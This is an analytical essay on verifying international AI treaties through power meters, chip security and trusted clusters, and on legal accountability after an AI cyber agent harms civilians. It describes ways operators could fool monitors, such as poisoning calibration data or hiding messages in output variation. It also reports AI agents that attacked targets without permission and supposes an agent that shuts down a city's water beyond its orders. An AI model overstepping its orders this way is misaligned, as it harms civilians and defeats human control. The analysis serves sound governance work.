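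Security features in a data centre's chips offer the clearest view of what the centre is doing. But the state under inspection owns the chips, and its companies may have designed or made them. Such features also have a poor track record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

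The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, and large AI projects have many potential witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These are civilian projects, and a classified military project could use fewer people, all of them vetted. If AI did more of the engineering, there would be even fewer potential witnesses.

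### What a power meter can reveal

An inspector can attach a power meter to a cable without trusting anything inside the computer. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computing work an operator could hide from a perfect meter.

The difficulty is that a calculation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can therefore run the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on hidden work. Leaving aside fans and other overheads, the energy limit is:

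hidden operations = declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost per declared operation) ÷ lowest cost per hidden operation

If 100 units of declared work could use from 8 to 12 joules each, and hidden work uses 4 joules per unit, the operator can hide 100 × (12 − 8) ÷ 4 = 100 units, provided the machine has enough spare time.

Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip put the upper limit on hidden work at 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. Real operators may be unable to reach this limit, but Kimpson and colleagues give a cheating schedule that hides at least 41 per cent. With the strictest extra checks, including re-running the declared work under observed conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that amounts to 5,900 chips, enough for a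 project that would count as large-scale under the six-layer scheme.

Meters are better at recognising the type of work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97 per cent accuracy in distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model to get answers) and from non-AI work, using the power draw of a single Nvidia H200. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) attempts something similar with the chip's built-in counters, which add less overhead but are easier for the operator to falsify.

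Inspectors may not need examples of forbidden work to detect it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200 GPU's supply current during permitted work and flagged anything that didn't match. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

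The monitor's weak point is its reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. An operator could therefore hide that kind of training by running a training job for 90 seconds while inspectors calibrate the monitor.

These were tests on single chips, and Kimpson's used a tiny model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks at whole facilities, but relies mainly on synthetic data because real measurements are proprietary. An operator could also use batteries to smooth out the power pattern that reveals training, although a meter on the batteries would detect this.

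Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that a chip is training a model. The chip's power draw would probably be much the same whether the model was learning to plan air strikes or parcel deliveries.

### Checking a model without seeing it

Defence ministries will not hand their models to foreign inspectors, so inspectors need a way to test a model they cannot copy. One option is confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two parties supply encrypted data to a program both have approved. The state supplies the model, the inspectors supply the tests, and the chip signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The method depends on chip security that researchers have repeatedly broken.

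The other option is a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides guard. The inspectors provide and secure the chips, while the state controls the cables, the walls and what people carry out. A check could work like this:

1. A device at the edge of the state's data centre sends the inspectors a hash of everything that enters or leaves.
2. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random.
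3. The state brings the matching data and the model to the trusted cluster.
4. The cluster confirms the hashes, re-runs the work and checks that the declared model produces the same output.
5. The cluster tests whether the model complies with the rule, and only the verdict leaves the building.

A pass-or-fail verdict is one bit of information, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits. The state therefore risks leaking very little, but inspectors who see only the verdict can't investigate an odd result. The proposal for the six-layer scheme suggests letting human auditors see a limited amount of additional information, or using AI auditors whose memory the state can wipe afterwards.

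In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed the device for the first step. It splits the light in the optical cables so that each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have sabotaged. The researchers have not built the hardware, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

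The design can still leak data, because a language model's output can vary slightly between runs and an operator can hide messages in the variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could secretly send out 40 megabits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the output exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage.

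Faked hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day, which is too little to move a model but may be enough for military use. A position anywhere on Earth, accurate to about ten metres, takes roughly 42 bits, so a data centre could secretly send out more than 20 target locations a day.

Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200s. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, and the experiments support that judgement. A treaty signed today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. A draft treaty, *An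 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), already requires states to switch off AI hardware whose use nobody can verify.

### The hardware in a data centre and in a drone

In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets on its own. The smaller Orin modules take up less space than a bank card and use roughly 7 to 25 watts. By early 2025, frontier AI developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 100 megawatts, as much as four million Orin modules running at 25 watts.

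Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small an AI facility can be before outsiders lose sight of it.

| Hardware | Approximate power | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| One drone module | 25 watts | Nothing |
| 100 H100s | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
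| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment that satellites can usually find, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 megawatts | A site that is difficult to hide, though not impossible |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records also help. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest could be traced, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

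Nvidia is working on location checks for its chips, mainly to stop smuggling. The company has given no start date, and outside analysts say the checks would be accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not to show whether it is in a university or a nearby army base.

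### Military red lines that hardware checks could support

Limits on military models are among the rules the six-layer scheme might verify. Inspectors can't observe what a model is for, so states would first have to turn a rule like "no large model for planning attacks" into something testable, such as a ban on certain weapons data or a maximum score on a targeting test. A data ban would be hard to apply to satellite images of vehicles, which can be used to train a model to count either lorries or tanks.

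*Verifying International Agreements on AI* qualifies this rule by noting that "small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications". The scheme could check most of a large model's training data but might miss a small final portion. A state could train a permitted model under inspection and then teach it about weapons on a few machines elsewhere, much as an army can alter an open-weight model.

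Checks on which model a data centre runs look more promising. Two nuclear powers could agree, for example, that the computers analysing missile warnings will run only a model version that has passed agreed tests. Such a system might need just a few servers, which is below the scale the scheme was designed for. Chip logs and network taps might still work there because they record what the machines do, but power meters and whistleblowers probably would not.

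Mass surveillance may be better suited to this kind of verification, because it requires more computing. Suppose a government wants a language model to process 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) a day on each of 300 million people. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second, it would need about 17,000 chips. The real number could be much lower, because models read text faster than they write it. The work might still occupy a data centre that inspectors could find, although persuading an intelligence service to let them in would be harder.

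Hardware checks are almost useless for verifying limits on autonomous drones. A few ordinary graphics cards can train a small vision model for a drone, and the drone does not use a data centre when it attacks. A hacking agent can run on rented servers among thousands of other customers' programs. In both cases, inspecting the hardware would not show whether a person approved the attack.

### Computing limits as arms control

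Some proposals limit the amount of computing. The 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach the training limit in about a month, and a cluster that size would be hard to find by satellite. Enforcing the limit would therefore depend on tracking the chips from the factory.

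The draft treaty is about superintelligence, but Fujimoto and Benz suggested in June 2026 that computing limits might suit military AI better than AI in general. They hypothesize that the amount of computing correlates more strongly with specific risks in military uses. A limit on military systems alone would also spare civilian research.

They offer no data for this, and the drone is a counterexample. More computing power could reduce some military risks, since a larger vision model may be better at recognising a surrender. An army could also easily avoid a limit on military systems alone by having a model trained in a civilian data centre and then transferred to it. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that civilian and military AI are hard to separate. They compare this to the problem facing the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system, partly because most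 biological research has peaceful uses too.

The hypothesis is testable, and Fujimoto and Benz propose studying how computing affects the abilities behind autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. Researchers could train similar models with increasing amounts of computing and score each one on all three. They would also need to measure civilian risks, such as help with fraud, in the same way, because the hypothesis compares these with military abilities. They should report the three military results separately. If target recognition stops improving at a scale that fits on a drone while strategic planning keeps improving, a computing limit could make sense for planning systems but would be pointless for drones.

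## Responsibility and penalties after a violation

Proving that a state crossed a red line achieves little unless somebody acts on the proof. Suppose two states are at war, and an officer in one state's cyber command orders an AI agent to stop the pumps that supply an enemy barracks. The pumps serve only soldiers, so Article 54 of Additional Protocol I does not protect them. The agent enters the water company's network and shuts down a controller that also runs the city's main pumping station. For five days 400,000 people have no tap water, and eleven dialysis patients die, an outcome nobody in the cyber command wanted.

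### Detecting the attack and naming the attacker

A water company may not realise at first that anyone attacked it. In 2021 officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had raised the lye setting at the town's water plant more than a hundredfold. The FBI later said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the change, and a former city manager blamed an employee's mistake.

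Once investigators have ruled out a technical fault, they compare the servers, malicious code and stolen passwords with those from earlier intrusions. They also consider who had a motive. Intelligence agencies may add an intercepted order or an informant's account, which is often the best evidence but also the hardest to publish.

Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces copied from North Korean hackers, but in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Attribution is faster when the context is obvious. Hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network on the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Western governments publicly blamed Russia that May.

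"High confidence" in such an announcement is an analyst's judgement and doesn't correspond to any legal standard. The International Court of Justice expects "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave accusations, but governments can impose sanctions on much weaker evidence.

Analysts have linked hackers to a country through their working hours, spelling mistakes and programming habits. These clues are less useful when an AI agent writes fresh code around the clock. But if the agent runs on a commercial model, the supplier may have the account and payment details, the user's network addresses, the prompts and the agent's commands. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the hackers had used its model.

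The prompts could be especially valuable evidence because they show what a person asked for. A prompt that named only the barracks as the target would support the claim of an accident, while one that named the city would support a war crimes charge.

A careful attacker can avoid being traced through supplier records by running an open-weight model on its own servers. It could also open accounts under false names, or use a supplier in its own country, which would probably not answer a foreign investigator. Supplier records are therefore more likely to expose careless operators than a well-prepared cyber command.

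### Investigation inside the attacking state

The Geneva negotiators left investigation to the state that used the weapon. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS had five paragraphs on accountability:

- States, warring parties and individuals remain responsible at all times, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.
- States must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command.
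- States should provide understandable controls, guidance and training.
- States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction.
- States must ensure "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have violated IHL, and to respond appropriately.

The draft does not specify who should receive the reports, so a memo to the officer's own superior might be enough.

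Delegates argued over the last two paragraphs in September, according to United Nations transcripts. On 2 September, Ukraine said that the duties to suppress and investigate violations are customary law and do not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal". The Chair instead made the text more deferential to governments, saying the next day that he had reworded both paragraphs to reflect varying national obligations and had cut the one on investigations to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

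The Chair later listed responsibility and accountability measures among the main parts of the adopted report. No outside body checks whether a state investigates an incident or what it concludes. The paragraphs might not apply to the water supply, because states disagree about whether code is a weapon.

In 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military investigated its own conduct and concluded that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. It published a redacted report and disciplined 16 people, but nobody faced criminal charges. The families in Minab have so far been given even less information.

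Additional Protocol I provides for an outside investigator, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which can examine serious violations if the states involved consent. Since its creation in 1991, it has carried out one investigation, in eastern Ukraine in 2017. A future treaty could require its members to consent to investigations in advance.

Any investigator would also need to reconstruct what the agent did. In the September debate, the British delegate explained that "traceable" usually refers to the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not to identifying the accountable person. An investigation of the water shutdown would need both, but the negotiators dropped traceability from the final text.

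### What the attacking state owes

State responsibility is the simplest issue. The GGE's 2022 report confirmed that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts involving lethal autonomous weapons, as it is for any others, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS concludes 2022 work*.

Under the general articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Article 4 treats the conduct of a state organ as the state's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies this to a military cyber command that deploys an autonomous system, and concludes that attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the action. An attacking state therefore couldn't escape responsibility by arguing that the system had exceeded its orders, just as states are already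 responsible for soldiers who exceed theirs.

If a private hacking group had run the agent, the victim would have to prove under Article 8 that the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This gives governments a reason to use such groups.

The victim must still show a breach. Harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target is not always illegal, so the case would probably depend on what precautions the attacking state took. If the officer could have learned from a network diagram that the barracks and the city shared a controller, and nobody checked, the state probably breached its duty to do everything feasible to avoid civilian harm, even though nobody intended that harm.

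*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* describes an accountability vacuum, because rules for online platforms exclude states and international humanitarian law assumes human operators. This is an exaggeration for state responsibility, because an attack is attributable to the state through the cyber command that fielded the agent and the people who planned the attack.

A state responsible for a violation must stop it and make reparation, for example by paying for repairs and compensating the patients' families. Collecting the money is much harder. In 2005 a claims commission found that Ethiopia had broken international law by bombing a reservoir that supplied an Eritrean city. The commission could rule only because both countries had accepted its authority after their war. The International Court of Justice also needs both states' consent to rule on a dispute.

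Voters may never learn that their government was responsible for a violation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state can keep every record that international law might require without showing any of them to its parliament or public.

### When nobody intended the harm

Criminal courts judge people, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind.

| Person | Possible charge | Main obstacle in the water case |
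|---|---|---|
| The officer who gave the order | Intentionally attacking civilian objects | The officer meant to stop only the barracks pumps |
| The officer's commander | Failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates | Perhaps no subordinate committed a crime |
| An engineer who built the agent | Aiding a war crime | The engineer knew nothing of this attack |
| A manager at the model's supplier | Aiding a war crime | The manager may not have known what the customer was doing |

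In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a "responsibility gap". According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products but cannot foresee what a learning machine will do, so society must either ban the machine or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies it to AI agents, whose users, developers and deployers each lack complete control.

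Commanders could be held responsible for what AI agents do under their command, but criminal liability would be hard to establish. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which *Law at the Speed of AI* cites in its chapter on defence, require commanders to prevent and suppress violations and, where necessary, report them. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) also makes a military commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander should have known about. But this liability requires a crime by someone under the commander's control, and an AI agent cannot commit one. An agent may also act days after the officer authorised it, so a commander can plausibly deny knowing about its specific actions.

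The duty to take precautions is a better reply because it applies before the attack, when people are plainly still making decisions. An officer can't predict every command an agent will send, but can decide whether to release it, which networks it may enter and what someone must check beforehand, so failing to look at the network diagram is a human mistake.

Matthias's premise has also become weaker. In the British test of July 2026, agents attacked real targets without permission. Since then, no cyber command can credibly say it did not know that agents might exceed their orders, even if the individual action was hard to foresee.

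That argument establishes carelessness, which national military law can punish as dereliction of duty, but it would rarely prove a war crime. The officer might receive a reprimand for eleven deaths, and many people would find that inadequate. The legal philosopher John Danaher calls this kind of mismatch a retribution gap. The gap existed before AI, as Kunduz showed, but agents will probably widen it because they make more of the decisions.

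*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a proof that accountability is impossible for groups of people and AI agents under formally specified conditions. Armed forces have a practical but incomplete way to handle this. A navy may remove a captain whose ship runs aground even if the captain was asleep, because the captain accepted that responsibility along with the command. A cyber command could likewise name one officer to answer for each agent's operation. Imprisoning that officer for an unforeseeable result would be unfair, but losing a command is a milder penalty that would still give the officer a strong reason to check the agent.

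Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong for states, which remain responsible even without such control. It is more convincing for individuals, since it is hard to blame someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm.

### The ICC policy on cyber-enabled crimes

On 3 December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office issued its Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes, which covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, aggression and offences against the administration of justice. The office holds that the court's statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace, according to the American Society of International Law. The policy does not expand the court's jurisdiction, according to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*.

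EFF, a digital rights group that welcomed the draft policy, gives the example of cyberattacks that disable hospitals or other essential services and cause injury or death. The water shutdown fits that description, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent. Under the statute, a person also intends a result if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. That could matter if the cyber command kept using the agent after it had cut off water to a second and third city, because the officers could hardly claim that they expected it to cut off only the barracks.

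The International Criminal Court could take the case if the city were in a member state, even if the officer came from a non-member such as Russia or the United States. The court has no police, however, so an officer who stays at home may never face trial.

Prosecutors would also need evidence from private companies. CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse* gives this as one reason the policy matters to operators of internet infrastructure. An AI supplier's logs could be just as important, so companies should decide before a war how they will answer requests for them.

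### Sanctions, export controls and the veto

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on every state's behalf, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. China, Russia and the United States are therefore practically immune from Council sanctions, and they are among the states most likely to field advanced agents. A permanent member can also veto sanctions against its allies. The General Assembly can condemn an attack but cannot order sanctions.

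Governments usually respond to violations alone or in groups. In late 2023 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard interfered with controllers at several American water utilities. In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned six Iranian officials, freezing any American assets they held and barring Americans from doing business with them. The EU has had a similar system for cyberattacks since 2019, though all 27 members must agree to each sanction. Such measures probably do little harm to an officer who has no foreign bank account and no plans to travel. They are useful mainly because a government publicly names a person and commits itself to the accusation.

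Export controls on advanced AI chips can be a harsher penalty because they can slow the training of large models. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022. Such controls are much less effective against small systems, such as the Russian attack drone that contained an Nvidia module.

Restrictions on chip sales are a poor penalty for crossing a red line. A penalty influences a state's behaviour only if the state can avoid it by complying. The United States restricts chip sales to China for broader strategic reasons, so China would probably face most of the same restrictions even if it kept every AI agent under strict human control. A more useful threat would be specific and include a stated way to end the measure. One example is a threat to cut off the suppliers of a unit that refused to account for an attack.

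Contract penalties reach only a supplier's own customers.

### Three treaties compared

| Treaty | How a violation comes to light | Who can block action | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations, inspections and laboratory tests | No single member, because members can decide by vote | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
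| Mine Ban Convention | Annual reports by states and monitoring by campaigners | No single member, but the treaty relies mostly on shame | Members destroyed more than 55 million mines; several later left |
| CCW | Mostly national reports and meetings | Any party, because decisions need consensus | No confirmed wartime use of the blinding lasers it bans; far less success with mines |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest machinery for investigating violations. Its inspectors visit chemical plants and military sites, and a member can demand a surprise inspection of another, though no state is known to have done so. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed investigation that had been identifying who used chemical weapons in Syria. The convention's members voted 82 to 24 the next year to let their own organisation name the perpetrators, and it has since blamed the Syrian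 air force for several attacks. A treaty on AI red lines could give its investigators the power to name violators from the start and let a majority of members send them.

AI differs from chemical weapons in the physical evidence available to inspectors. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile of nerve agent and watch workers destroy it, and sarin leaves residues in soil and blood. Deleting one copy of an AI hacking agent doesn't show whether other copies exist.

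The Mine Ban Convention depends much more on reputation. Its members report every year, and campaigners publish their own survey of who makes and uses mines. The treaty allows for fact-finding missions, but its members have relied on quieter consultations. This suggests an AI treaty could have some effect without inspectors if journalists and researchers could spot violations.

Mines are unusually easy to stigmatise, however, because people can photograph a mine and the child it injured. A photograph of a drone's victim would not show whether the drone or a pilot chose the target. The Mine Ban Convention's exit rules also proved weak in wartime. A state may not withdraw during a war, but in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the convention does not provide for. A red line on AI would likewise be hardest to uphold during a war.

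One advantage of the CCW is that China, Russia and the United States belong to it. Its ban on blinding lasers shows that such states can accept a prohibition before a weapon spreads, at least when few generals consider the weapon essential. But including the great powers makes it much harder to agree on new rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the CCW has not passed any new laws regulating weapons in 30 years, though this leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

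### A treaty among willing states

The November conference again failed to open treaty negotiations, but supporters could negotiate without the states that object. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives an idea of how many might take part. Bot Mutiny reports that Austria and six other countries had wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

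Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that discussing the subject outside the CCW would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia prefers the CCW because it has a veto there. Britain's view deserves more weight, since it regards the CCW as uniquely suited to the work and wants to preserve the consensus reached there. Even the majority in the UN General Assembly has so far deferred to the CCW, calling on its parties in resolution 80/57 to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation".

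The best argument for leaving the CCW is that willing states could write a treaty with the provisions that consensus removes. They could require members to accept outside investigations, make it a crime to release an agent without the required approval, and refuse to export components to forces that won't disclose their rules. They could also cover cyber agents, which may fall outside the CCW's mandate. The treaty would indirectly affect some powerful states that don't join. For instance, an American unit using a base in a member state might be barred from keeping certain weapons or running certain operations there.

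If the attacker in the water case never joined the new treaty, the treaty would not bind it, and the city would have to rely on existing law and sanctions. Supporters would also lose influence in Geneva if their governments had too few diplomats for two negotiations. But the two negotiations need not compete before the GGE's mandate ends in 2028, because a willing group could spend that time drafting the investigation rules and testing them on its own forces. The first test could be a staged attack on a water company, with one member acting as the attacker and another having to prove that member's responsibility.
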